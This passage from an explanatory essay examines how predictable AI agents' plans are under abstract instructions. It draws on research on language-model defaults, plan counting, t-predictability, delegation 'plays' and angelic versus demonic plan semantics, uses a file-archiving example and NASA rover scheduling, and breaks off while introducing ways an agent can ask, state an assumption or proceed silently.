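The researchers used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as "provide warnings about weather conditions". They used a language model to extract or propose candidates, partly from prompts that developers had published, and kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements and left out the other ten. Short programs and language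 models checked whether the answers met each requirement. In a sample, the language models' judgements matched human judgements 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Because that threshold is strict, the other 58.9% includes many cases where models met the requirement often but not reliably. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%.

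Results varied widely around that average. Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, like the weather warning. This is a problem for anyone who delegates, because the conditional requirements are also the ones people forget. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told, so many of the developers' instructions asked for things the model would have done anyway.

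The defaults were also unstable. Yang and colleagues varied which other requirements the prompt stated and measured how much the results for a given requirement changed. The standard deviation was 8.9% for unstated requirements, more than twice as large as for stated ones. So a user who adds one requirement to a prompt can change how the model handles another that was left unstated.

Changing the model had similar effects. The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved results, but compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim, so a user who relied on that default could have lost it without changing the prompt.

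These models are old now, so 41.1% is probably too low for current ones. Even in this study, the newest type of model, o3-mini, reliably met about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 did. The instability may have lasted longer, because developers still retrain their models, and retraining can change a particular default even when defaults improve on average.

Stating every requirement can make a model less reliable at meeting them. The models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore tried stating only some of the requirements and leaving the rest to the model. A program that searched for the best selection improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Because this approach deliberately relies on the model's defaults,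 they also recommend checking every requirement, stated or not, whenever the prompt or model changes.

Yang and colleagues consider all this a bigger problem for developers than for ordinary users, who can ask again until they get one good answer. Asking again works for travel advice, but much less well for an agent that deletes files.

A learned default leaves almost no trace of where it came from. A log records what the agent did, but not what else it could have done. The defaults become visible only in statistics from many runs. Yang and colleagues needed over 1.5 million model calls to study 60 requirements. A user can ask the model for a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the choice.

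### Choosing which files to archive

In the archiving example, the user would most want to trace the choice of rule for selecting files, because that rule determines what happens to Riverside. The table gives one way each mechanism could settle it.

| Mechanism | Possible rule | What decides it | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Last-modified date | The order of the methods, or the cost function | Methods tried and rejected, if the planner saves them |
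| Guessing the purpose | Creation date | The purpose that best explains the request | The inferred purpose |
| Deferral | Oldest files first, until there is enough space | The limits in the plan and the state of the drive | A log of the files moved and the space free at each point |
| Learned default | Last-modified date | What was usual in training | The commands the agent ran |

The agent's choice to select files by creation date needs an explanation. Suppose the user had also asked it to send the list of files to the auditors. Saving space wouldn't explain that request, but keeping a record of the year's work would, and such a record would reasonably include whatever people created in 2025. The agent may infer this purpose correctly and still remove the Riverside budget, which someone edits every day. If the agent gave only the inferred purpose, the user would have the reason for removing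 the budget but would have to work out that the budget would be removed.

Deferral could keep Riverside's files from being archived, though only by accident. The interpreter would archive last year's untouched files, oldest first, and stop once, say, 200 gigabytes were free. Riverside only began in October, so its files are near the end of the list, and the interpreter would reach them only if archiving the older projects didn't free enough space. The user can't tell from the plan whether that will happen, but a log of the free space after each batch would explain the outcome completely. The figure of 200 gigabytes would itself be a filled-in choice, since the instruction is only to "free space".

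A language-model agent can combine these approaches. It might compare the four possible lists, consider what the user wants the space for, and look at the drive before deciding, in which case the comparison would appear in its log. But it could easily use the last-modified date without considering another rule, because scripts that tidy up old files so often do. The log would then contain only a command that reads the dates and one that copies the files, just as it would if the user had asked for last-modified dates.

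## Why the exact course is hard to predict

A log or a trace helps only after the agent has acted. A user who wants to know beforehand exactly what the agent will do has to foretell six steps from the twelve words of the archiving instruction. Four things make this hard:

1. Each open choice multiplies the number of possible plans.
2. The user doesn't know the rule by which the interpreter chooses.
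3. Some choices depend on facts that the interpreter meets only during execution.
4. Later choices depend on earlier ones.

A more abstract instruction leaves more choices open, so the user is less likely to predict the whole course. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, compares two ways of telling a subordinate to arrange a trip to Los Angeles airport. One is "Get me to LAX on Monday". The other is an order to book a flight for Monday through a particular website, non-stop if possible, with a car and a hotel. A user who gives the longer order can expect those bookings, but one who gives the shorter order can't even be sure that the subordinate will book a flight.

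This argument is only about the course. The outcome can be much easier to predict.

### Counting the plans

The archiving example has four ways to select the files, three destinations, two answers on compression and three ways to remove the originals. That makes

4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 complete plans.

If the user adds "to the archive server", 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 plans remain. The number of plans grows quickly with the number of gaps. Twenty gaps with three possible answers each allow 3²⁰ plans, or about 3.5 billion.

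Multiplying this way overcounts if some answers exclude each other. For example, a cloud service that can't unpack files would rule out some ways of checking the copy. But 72 can also be far too low, because it ignores the order of steps within a plan. An agent can pack ten project folders one at a time in 3,628,800 different orders. And if a gap takes a quantity instead of an item from a list, the number of possibilities may be unlimited. Miller writes that the Hail Mary pass allows a "literally infinite variety" of behaviours.

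*Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that counts all the plans up to a given length without listing them. The program translates the planning problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan, then converts the formula into a form that makes the solutions quick to count. It can handle trillions of plans and work out what share of them contain a given action. In the paper's small example, an academic has to give a conference talk and may or may not get ready first. Of the two possible plans, both include waking up, one includes getting ready, and neither includes going on sleeping.

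By the same calculation, 24 of the 72 archiving plans, or a third, delete the originals at once. This share would equal the user's risk of immediate deletion only if the interpreter picked a plan at random, with every plan equally likely. Depending on the agent, immediate deletion might never happen or might happen every time.

For the same reason, a large number of plans makes prediction hard only when users don't know how the interpreter chooses among them, which is usually the case. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but anyone who knows the code can open it on the first try. Similarly, a user who guesses blindly among 72 plans will be right 1.4% of the time, but one who knows the agent's habits will do far better.

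### An unknown rule, and whether to simulate it

A planner that copies as little as possible and one that frees as much space as possible select different files, but both are deterministic. A user who knows which planner is running can predict its selection with certainty, while a user who considers the two equally likely will be right half the time.

According to *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021), behaviour that is perfectly predictable under one model of an agent may be unpredictable to an observer who isn't sure which model describes the agent. That observer has to consider every possible continuation under each model.

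One objection is that a user can predict a deterministic planner's output without knowing its rule. The user could run the planner on a copy of the drive and read the plan. The planner will produce the same plan again if the inputs stay the same.

A test run can predict the real run, but only if the inputs match exactly. One different file changed the search of NASA's Remote Agent when the conditions were supposed to be identical. On the shared drive, suppose a test run at nine o'clock lists a Riverside contract last edited in November. At twenty past nine a colleague corrects a typo in it, which gives the file a 2026 date, so the real run at ten leaves it on the drive. Language-model agents are even harder to simulate because they can behave differently when given the same input twice.

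Simulation also takes as much computing as planning. There is no general shortcut, because a correct prediction of a planner's full output is itself a plan, so a method that always predicted quickly would also plan quickly. Speck and colleagues list deciding whether a plan of limited length exists as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Counting the plans is probably harder, and researchers consider it harder still to find the exact share that contain a particular action. These results describe the worst case, and an archiving job with four gaps is far from it. For a small job, a test run mainly takes the time the user spends reading the result.

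The objection holds for a planner that works from stable data. But even then, the user is reading the machine's prediction, so the objection doesn't show that the user can predict the course from the instruction.

### Facts that turn up during execution

No simulation includes facts that don't exist yet. A pilot who flew in a jet with an AI agent, ready to take over, gives an example in the defence publication War on the Rocks. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot would hardly change the route. For the agent, "the option space explodes", and it may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the boundary.

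This is a pilot's judgement about a hypothetical case, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It does suggest that users may misjudge which facts matter. Someone who has worked only with human pilots would consider a closed corner a detail and wouldn't ask about it beforehand.

A user could give instructions for such facts in advance, such as to use the external disk if the server is full, or to skip a file if a colleague has it open. A few such instructions are worth writing, but ten facts that can each turn out in two ways give 1,024 combinations, most of which will never occur. Even a user who knows the agent's rule perfectly can be wrong about the facts it is applied to. If each of ten independent facts is 98% likely to be as expected, the chance that all ten are as expected is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so the user will be wrong about at least one of them about 18% of the time.

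This matters more when the surroundings change often. It matters a great deal for an aircraft on patrol, but little for an agent that archives files over a quiet weekend.

### Choices that depend on each other

If the user guesses the wrong rule for selecting files, other guesses may go wrong too. For example, if the system selects more files than the user expected, they might not fit on the archive server, and the system would then send them somewhere the user didn't expect.

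Dependence can also help the user, because an early action may reveal the later ones. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, measure this with what they call *t-predictability*. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer all the rest:

P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here S is the starting state, G is the goal and T is the number of actions in the plan. If t is zero, the observer must infer the whole course from the goal alone, as the user does in the archiving example.

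In one example from Fisac and colleagues, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5. An observer can then guess that target 4 is next, but not the order of the other three. If the robot begins at target 1, the observer can be fairly sure it will go on to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The researchers built a planner that chooses openings like this one, even when they make the route longer.

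The researchers tested this online with 200 participants, after some exclusions. Participants watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets, then predicted the order of the rest. They predicted significantly better when the robot had planned for the number of moves they saw. The success rates predicted by the researchers' model had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual rates.

Early actions help a watching user predict the rest of a plan, even if the choices are unrelated, because they rule out other plans. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the start of a plan a higher score the fewer ways of completing it the human still considers possible. In the archiving example, there are 72 possible plans before the agent starts. Once the user has seen how it selects the files, 18 remain. Learning the destination reduces this to six, and learning whether the agent compresses the files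 reduces it to three. But a user who has to approve the task beforehand, or who has gone home, doesn't see these actions.

### The chance of getting everything right

Suppose the user knows the agent well and guesses each choice correctly with a probability of 0.9. If the guesses are independent, the probability of guessing all four choices in the archiving example is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. For twenty choices it is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. If the user specifies the destination, only three choices remain and the probability rises to 0.73. Specifying the destination removes two thirds of the possible plans but raises the probability by only seven percentage points, because the user would probably have guessed the destination anyway.

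The result changes if the guesses aren't independent. Throughout the table, the accuracy for each choice is 0.9, and only the correlation between errors changes.

| How errors occur | All four right | All twenty right | Average errors in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.66 | 0.12 | 2 |
| All together or not at all | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Spread over as many runs as possible | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |

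Errors occur together when every choice follows from one guess about the purpose, as with the wedding and the lecture in the village hall. The user is then completely surprised in one run out of ten. If the errors are independent, something surprises the user in almost nine runs out of ten, but usually only a few choices are wrong.

Most real tasks probably fall somewhere in between. Let cᵢ mean that the user guesses choice i correctly. Then, whatever the dependence,

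P(c₁, …, cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

If the probability of guessing the first choice correctly is 0.9, and the probability for each later choice is 0.98 because a correct guess makes the next one easier, then the probability of guessing all twenty correctly is 0.61. This is the product of the individual probabilities. None of them can be greater than 1, so each additional open choice either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

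That holds only if a more abstract instruction adds gaps and changes nothing else, which isn't always the case. Yang and colleagues found that stating one requirement can change how a language model handles another, so adding a detail might make some other choice harder to predict. A short instruction can also convey its purpose. "Make room for the video team by noon" leaves much open, but it rules out the 30-day holding folder. So more abstract instructions tend to make a machine's course harder to predict, with exceptions.

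### Competence, workload and unpredictability

An instruction with no gaps would make the machine more predictable, but it would take the user more work to give. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a trade-off among three quantities: how competently the user and the machine do the job together, how much work the user puts in, and how unpredictable the machine is to the user. To reach a given level of competence, the user has to accept some mixture of work and unpredictability. Handing over a task reduces the user's work but makes the machine's behaviour less predictable, and taking the task back has the opposite effect.

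In the archiving example, a user who settles all four choices has more work but few surprises, while one who leaves them to the agent can give the instruction in a few seconds but faces 72 possible plans. A fixed script that always selects by last-modified date and always copies to the archive server would avoid both the work and the uncertainty. But it would be less competent than the agent, because it would fail whenever the server was full.

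According to Miller's 2005 paper, automation increases when a machine accepts more abstract tasks, needs less approval or controls more resources. A user can therefore give an abstract instruction and still require approval for the plan, which makes the course more predictable but takes some of the user's time. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller notes that calling a play is very quick, more detailed instructions take longer, and negotiating or reviewing a plan takes longer still. Miller (2014) concludes in *Delegation and transparency* that if automation is to save people any mental work, they usually can't be aware of everything it does and why.

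Better design can sometimes reduce both work and unpredictability. Playbook's four required items are a plausible example, since the user settles some of the most important choices with a few clicks. The trade-off between the two is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating how predictable any one design will be.

A system can also do better on average while its failures get worse. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan studied people who supervised several time-critical tasks at once. The highest level of automation performed best on several measures but had more catastrophic errors. A user who looks only at average performance could easily overlook those errors, though whether they would have surprised the operators is a separate question.

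### Plays that fit badly

A play saves work because someone has prepared it for a familiar kind of situation. Miller, Parasuraman and colleagues later ran three experiments on situations where operators had either no play for what they needed or one that fitted poorly. The researchers wanted to know whether people who were used to good plays would become complacent, lose practice at manual control or rely on the automation when they shouldn't.

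Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, count this work among the studies in which plays improved mission performance and workload, compared with manual control or automation of single aircraft. An overall benefit can still hide poorer results at moments when no play fits. The machine's behaviour is also likely to be hardest to predict at those moments. An operator who calls a familiar play expects its usual behaviour, but if the play doesn't suit the situation, the machine has to depart from it or do something unhelpful.

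Fern and colleagues ran an experiment with six pairs of participants who shared a pool of simulated uncrewed aircraft. Each pair dealt with high-value targets, tracked military vehicles, marked civilian ones and answered chat messages. They used full manual control, tools that helped them manage the aircraft's sensors, or plays that took over some of the flying and sensor work. Plays gave higher accuracy and the highest combined score.

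The researchers had expected the benefit of plays to depend on how well the available plays suited each task, and the tools to help more generally. That expectation seems reasonable, and it limits how far the overall result applies to tasks for which nobody has written a play. The sample was also small and unusual, consisting of twelve men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had never flown uncrewed aircraft.

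Language-model agents do not need plays, which avoids some of this difficulty but leaves the user without a familiar play from which to predict what the agent will do.

### Does a more capable interpreter become easier to predict?

Greater competence makes an agent's ordinary choices easier to predict, because a sensible agent avoids foolish options. If one destination is fast, secure and already in use, and the others are slow or forbidden, a capable agent will choose the first, and most users will expect it to.

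It helps less when several options are almost equally good. Fisac and colleagues model an observer who expects a robot to choose cheap plans most of the time. The observer gives each plan **a** the probability

P(**a** | S, G) = e^(−βc(**a**)) / Σ e^(−βc(**ã**)),

where c is the plan's cost, the sum runs over all the feasible plans, and a larger β means that the observer expects the robot to be closer to optimal. Suppose there are three routes and β is 1. If they cost 10, 15 and 16, the observer gives the cheapest a probability of 0.99. If they cost 10, 10.5 and 11, the probability is only 0.51. The robot may take the best route in both cases, but in the second case the observer can't be confident which one that is.

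A more competent system can also be less predictable. In a second study, with physical robots, Fisac and colleagues found that participants worked more effectively with a robot that planned to be predictable than with one that took the shortest route, and they preferred the predictable robot. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) examined the two qualities separately in interfaces that adapt to the user. Greater predictability and greater accuracy each made users much more satisfied, and greater accuracy also improved their performance. A designer who improves an interpreter's accuracy therefore still has to consider whether users can predict what it will do.

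The objection is weakest when a capable agent finds a method that the user hadn't thought of. Suppose the archiving agent discovers that duplicate videos take up most of the drive. It might archive last year's files as instructed and then replace the duplicates with links to a single copy. This could be an excellent way to free space, but it isn't among the 72 plans, so a user who predicted the most likely of those plans would be wrong.

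A more capable agent's better judgement makes its course easier to predict, unless it uses unforeseen methods too often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an agent raises the user's accuracy in predicting ordinary choices from 90% to 98%. With twenty independent gaps in the plan, the chance of predicting the whole course rises from 12% to 67%. If the agent also has a 5% chance at each gap of using a method the user hadn't considered, the figure falls to 24%, which is still higher than with the less capable agent. The advantage disappears once the chance of an unforeseen method reaches about 8% per gap.

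Users also give larger tasks to agents they trust. Even if the capable agent never used an unforeseen method, the chance of predicting its whole course would fall to 0.13 on a task with a hundred gaps, about the same as for the weaker agent on a task with twenty.

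## What can still be predicted: outcomes, limits and ranges

A user who hands over a task with a hundred unspecified choices can hardly predict the course the agent will take, but may not need to. Someone who wants free space on a shared drive cares about the outcome, which is whether the space will be there. They may also care that the agent leaves running projects alone and finishes within two hours. These conditions can hold whichever course the agent takes. Predicting the outcome requires different knowledge from predicting whether such conditions will hold, and users can easily mistake confidence in the first for confidence in the second.

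### The chess argument

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would find the best move he could and predict it for either player. His belief affects only his forecast of the result, in which he gives Kasparov the higher probability of winning.

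He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he gets into the car because he is confident enough that they will arrive.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how an observer grows less sure of a program's exact actions, but more sure of their final result, as the program becomes more capable. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The article compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using exactly the probabilities that the observer would have given to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from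 Deep Blue is probably better than anything the observer had found, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

A reader commenting on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Expected Creative Surprises*, makes a similar point in objecting that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, yet one can be fairly sure of beating it. So a user can't tell from being surprised whether things are going well. If the archiving agent does something odd, it may have found a better method or misunderstood the task.

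The confidence has to come from what the passenger knows about the driver. Yudkowsky lists three things:

1. The friend wants him to catch the flight.
2. The friend plans well enough to get him there.
3. The friend knows the city well enough.

For abstract instructions, the most important condition is that the system has understood the goal correctly. A passenger being driven to a flight can be just as confident when the friend driving has the wrong airport in mind, but will end up in the wrong place however well the friend drives.

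Another commenter thinks there is nothing remarkable about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a fair objection to treating the matter as mysterious, and it also helps explain when the argument works. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat keeps measuring and correcting it. The outcome is predictable for the same reason when an archiving agent measures the free space after each batch and continues until there is enough. An agent that works through a fixed list and then stops may free too little space if the files are smaller than expected.

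Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about unpredictability to domains too complicated for perfect play, so it is consistent with the last section's finding that competence can make ordinary choices easier to predict. In noughts and crosses, an observer who knows the best moves can predict a perfect player quite well. Choosing between a fast, approved archive server and a forbidden cloud service is more like noughts and crosses than chess, because the best option is easy to identify.

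### Unstated limits

Yudkowsky knows what Kasparov wants "within the confines of the chess board", and the rules of chess limit how Kasparov can get it. He can't move twice in a row or take back a lost queen, so anyone who predicts his victory can also predict that he will win without doing either.

The drive to the airport has no such complete set of rules. The friend might get there by speeding, or by promising a neighbour that the passenger will pay for a borrowed car. The passenger's prediction would be correct in both cases, because it covered only the arrival. The passenger was relying on the backplane, Miller's term for the unspoken rules people share, to rule out such methods.

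The archiving instruction has the same weakness. A user who trusts the agent can be confident that the drive will have more free space, but not about what will happen to Riverside, the running project, because the instruction doesn't mention it. A more capable agent may even make things worse, since it can find more ways to free space, including some the user would have forbidden. The chess argument therefore supports predictions about a stated goal, but to predict whether the agent will respect an unstated limit, the user has to know something about all the courses of action it might take.

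### What an abstract action can lead to

Planning researchers can describe all those courses together. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (William Vega-Brown and Nicholas Roy, 2018) treats an abstract action as a set of detailed plans. It applies this idea to a robot that must cross a building whose doors open only when the robot presses the right switches. For example, one abstract action contains every path that stays inside region 2 and ends in region 3. There are infinitely many such paths, so the planner works with the condition that defines them instead of listing them.

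This approach, *angelic semantics*, comes from Marthi, Russell and Wolfe. Its central idea is the *reachable set*: all the states in which an abstract action could end, depending on how the interpreter refines it. Let R(a) be the set of plans that refine the abstract action a, and let γ(s, π) be the state that results from carrying out the whole plan π from state s. Then

Reach(s, a) = { γ(s, π) : π ∈ R(a) }.

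If at least one state in this set satisfies the goal, the planner can reach the goal by choosing the right refinement. The name "angelic" reflects the assumption that whoever makes the open choices will make them helpfully. This is reasonable for a planner, which makes those choices itself.

Programmers use the same idea for code they haven't written yet. In *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, an angelic operator takes the place of the missing code, and the programmer tests whether any choices would lead to a correct result. If none would, the programmer can abandon the approach without writing the rest.

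Illah Nourbakhsh's *Using Abstraction to Interleave Planning and Execution* defines the guarantee precisely for robots. An abstraction is *sound* if every step between two abstract states corresponds to some executable detailed plan. A plan for a night at the opera might have the steps "go to San Francisco" and "go to the opera", with no mention of car keys or petrol. If the abstraction is sound, there is some way to carry out each step, and the robot can work out the details of the first step before planning those of the second.

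Nourbakhsh tested this on Balin, a robot that roamed a university building and sang to professors to keep them happy. Its most detailed model had over a billion states. One level above that, planning took more than six hours without help from the higher levels and 0.31 seconds with it. Such savings are the main reason to plan abstractly, and they depend on a guarantee that there is some way to carry out the abstract plan. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) works with a similar definition: if the abstract plan achieves a condition, some executable refinement of the plan achieves it too.

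### Some refinement or every refinement

The user doesn't make the open choices, so it isn't enough for the user that a good refinement exists. With s₀ as the starting state, G as the set of states that satisfy the goal and L as a limit, the planner and the user need different guarantees:

- **For the planner:** there is some π in R(a) for which γ(s₀, π) is in G.
- **For the user's safety:** every π in R(a) respects L.

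Computer scientists call the second way of reasoning *demonic*, because it considers what would happen if a demon made the open choices. It makes sense even if the agent isn't hostile, because a user who doesn't know the agent's rule can rely on a limit only if it holds under every rule the agent might have.

In the archiving example, suppose that all 72 plans free at least 200 gigabytes within five weeks. Suppose also that the drive has a reliable register of closed projects and that nobody is using a closed project's files. Then only the 18 plans that select files by closed-project status are sure to leave files in use where they are. Under the other three rules, the agent may remove a file that a colleague still needs, such as a Riverside contract that nobody has edited since November but somebody reads every week.

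| Property | Plans sure to have it | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabytes free within five weeks | 72 | It will happen |
| 200 gigabytes free today | 48 | It depends on how the agent removes the originals |
| Thirty days for colleagues to object | 24 | It depends on how the agent removes the originals |
| Files in use stay on the drive | 18 | It depends on how the agent selects files |
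| Free space today and thirty days to object | 0 | It is impossible with these plans |

A planner required to spare files in use would find the 18 suitable plans and correctly report that the task was possible. But a user who hadn't stated that limit couldn't count on getting one of those plans, because the planner would have no reason to prefer them.

If the user adds "closed projects only", the 54 plans that break this limit drop out. The user still can't predict the destination, the compression or how the agent will remove the originals, but can be certain about Riverside, provided that the agent obeys and the register is right. Stating a limit therefore often takes much less effort than spelling out the steps, and it still makes what matters predictable.

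Checking every refinement of a large task would take too long, so a planner can use an approximation that suits the question. To show that a goal is possible, it only needs to find a state that meets the goal and that it can certainly reach. To show that every plan will stay within a limit on the final state, it needs a set that certainly includes every state it could reach, even if the set also includes some that it can't. If no state in this set breaks the limit, no plan will. If one does, it may be a false alarm, because the planner may not be able to reach that state.

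Some limits apply to the steps an agent takes, so a program has to examine those steps as well as the final state to check them. One such limit is "delete nothing until a checked copy exists". An agent that deletes the originals before checking the copy can leave the drive and the server in exactly the same state as an agent that checks first, even though it risked losing everything.

Even numerical bounds can mislead a user who overlooks this difference. Vega-Brown and Roy give each abstract action a lower and an upper bound on a cost such as travel time, and add these up along a plan. If one abstract plan takes at most 14 minutes and another that leads to the same places takes at least 15, their planner can discard the second without working out the details of either. It found near-optimal routes this way in problems with 10¹³ states. But the upper bound applies only to the best path within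 each action, because that is the path the planner will look for. The action also includes paths on which the robot circles region 2 a thousand times before leaving. A user would therefore be wrong to read "at most 14 minutes" as a promise about any robot that carries out the plan.

All of this requires a complete description of what the interpreter might do, such as an HTN planner's library of methods. A language-model agent has no such library and may do something outside the 72 plans. The firmest guarantees about its behavior come from controls in the harness, such as read-only access to Riverside's folder.

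### Forecasting a range

Many things a user wants to know have no useful limit that holds in every case. The archiving job might take a week if the network fails, but a user who wants to leave at six would rather know how long it usually takes. Simulating the job many times under varied conditions can give an estimate.

Operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to send the Mars rover Perseverance a master sequence that fixed the time and order of its activities. According to a comparison by JPL, these plans had to include a margin for delays. Operators now send the activities with criteria for when the rover may carry them out, and a program on the rover decides their timing and order. JPL began developing this system in 2016, started its test campaign in October 2021 and put it into use on 5 October 2023.

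The onboard planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends sufficiently earlier or later than expected. According to JPL (2025), it doesn't backtrack, which saves computing time, and the team on the ground tracks the order in which the planner will consider activities on particular days.

The order in which the planner considers activities can affect which ones fit. Suppose the rover has 75 minutes left for a 20-minute set of photographs and a 60-minute drive. If the planner considers the photographs first, the drive no longer fits. If an earlier activity ends five minutes early, the rover has 80 minutes left and both fit. Operators can't tell beforehand whether the rover will drive, because they don't know how long the earlier activity will take.

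Operators can simulate the day many times, drawing the uncertain durations at random each time, and count how often the drive takes place. This is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) used such simulations to set the activities' priorities, which determine the order in which the planner considers them. Searching for priorities in this way worked better than assigning fixed ones. The plan at the time was to use these techniques in the rover's ground operations. Chi and colleagues ran the simulations to make the schedules more robust, but operators can also use them to estimate how likely each activity is to take place.

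*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the onboard planner had been used for more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, with more than 12,000 activities carried out. These figures are good evidence that operators can work with a machine that decides its own timing, but they don't measure how accurately anyone forecast its schedules.

A forecast for the archiving job could work the same way. Suppose the agent selects 300 gigabytes by last-modified date, and the network copies between 50 and 100 megabytes per second, with every speed in that range equally likely. Copying then takes between 50 and 100 minutes, and less than 75 in two thirds of simulated runs. If the user doesn't know how the agent will select the files, the amount could be anywhere from 250 gigabytes, if it selects closed projects, to 400, if it goes by folder names, and the range widens to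 between 42 and 133 minutes. The user can still plan an evening around that without knowing which files the agent will copy.

Simulation is weaker evidence for a limit than for a range. If the agent never deletes a file in use during 1,000 independent simulated runs, the true rate of runs with such a deletion could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the simulated drive resembles the real one. If the simulated drive has no project like Riverside, the risk to Riverside can't be estimated from the simulation, however many runs there are.

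When a plan is complete before anyone carries it out, engineers can test that exact plan. Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* describes two drives that a generative AI system planned from orbital images. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than half a million variables. The rover's onboard planner, a separate system, builds its schedule on Mars, so operators can forecast only the range of schedules it might produce.

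### Choosing plans that people expect

A designer can also make the interpreter choose plans that people find easier to foresee. Researchers call a plan *explicable* if it fits what the observer expects of the agent, so that its steps make sense as they happen, and *predictable* if the observer can say what comes next. A cook who takes out a knife, a board and some onions is behaving explicably, even if nobody could have predicted that the onions would come before the carrots.

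*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes two ways for an agent to handle a person's expectations: it can conform to them (explicable planning) or change them by explaining how it really works (model reconciliation). *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) measures explicability and predictability separately. In its tests, searching for better plans clearly improved explicability but improved predictability less. Making plans more predictable also made them more explicable, which is unsurprising, since people are seldom baffled by a step they can foresee.

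Fisac and colleagues built a planner that tries to be predictable by choosing a route whose first t moves reveal the rest. In their online study, people predicted the route best when t matched the number of moves they had seen. Those who had seen none did best with the shortest route. A user who must approve an instruction before anything happens has also seen no moves, so an opening chosen to reveal the rest doesn't help, and the most ordinary efficient plan is the best choice.

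When the robot planned for two visible moves, its first two moves could look senseless, and many participants found it confusing or frustrating. One participant who had seen fewer moves wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." The robot that planned for one move received the best reviews overall. The online study probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers picked layouts where they expected it to help most.

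In the second, more practical study, 14 participants used a phone to steer a toy robot while a larger robot visited five targets on the floor. They had to get the toy to the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot arrived, so a wrong guess about its route could make them fail. This time the layouts were a balanced mixture, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred the predictable robot to the one that took the shortest route. In this small sample, better predictions also led to better teamwork, which accurate prediction does not guarantee.

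Making a route more predictable can make it longer. When cost is measured as distance, the formula that Fisac and colleagues use counts only the distance left after the first t actions, because the distance already covered cancels out. A planner that follows it strictly therefore does nothing to keep the opening short. Suppose the nearest first stop is 2 metres away and leaves three routes of 8, 8.5 and 9 metres. Another first stop is 4 metres away and leaves routes of 8, 13 and 14 metres. If the observer expects short routes as strongly as the researchers assumed, the chance of guessing the best continuation is 0.51 after the first opening and 0.99 after the second. With the more predictable opening, the robot travels 12 metres instead of 10, which is 20% further. The extra distance may be worthwhile when a person is working next to the robot, but hardly when the building is empty. Fisac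 and colleagues suggest balancing predictability for observers who have seen different numbers of moves. A designer could also limit the extra distance, for example by choosing the most predictable route that is at most 10% longer than the shortest.

For the archiving agent, the drawback of predictability is more likely to be a missed opportunity. An agent that uses only methods its user expects will leave the duplicate videos alone, although they take up most of the drive. Predictability also doesn't make a plan safe. Many users would guess that the agent selects files by last-modified date, and they could be right and still lose the Riverside contract. The limit "closed projects only" has a drawback too, since it frees 250 gigabytes instead of 300. But the user gives up the other 50 knowingly, and the agent can still deal with duplicate videos in closed projects by any method.

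## When agents ask, state an assumption or proceed in silence

The limit "closed projects only" protects Riverside, but only if the user thinks to state it. If the user doesn't, the agent may still come across the problem when it compares the possible lists of files. It can then respond in one of three ways:

- **Ask:** the agent puts the question to the user and waits for the answer before taking any step that depends on it.
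- **State an assumption:** the agent picks an answer, tells the user which one, and carries on.
- **Proceed in silence:** the agent picks an answer and carries on without mentioning it.

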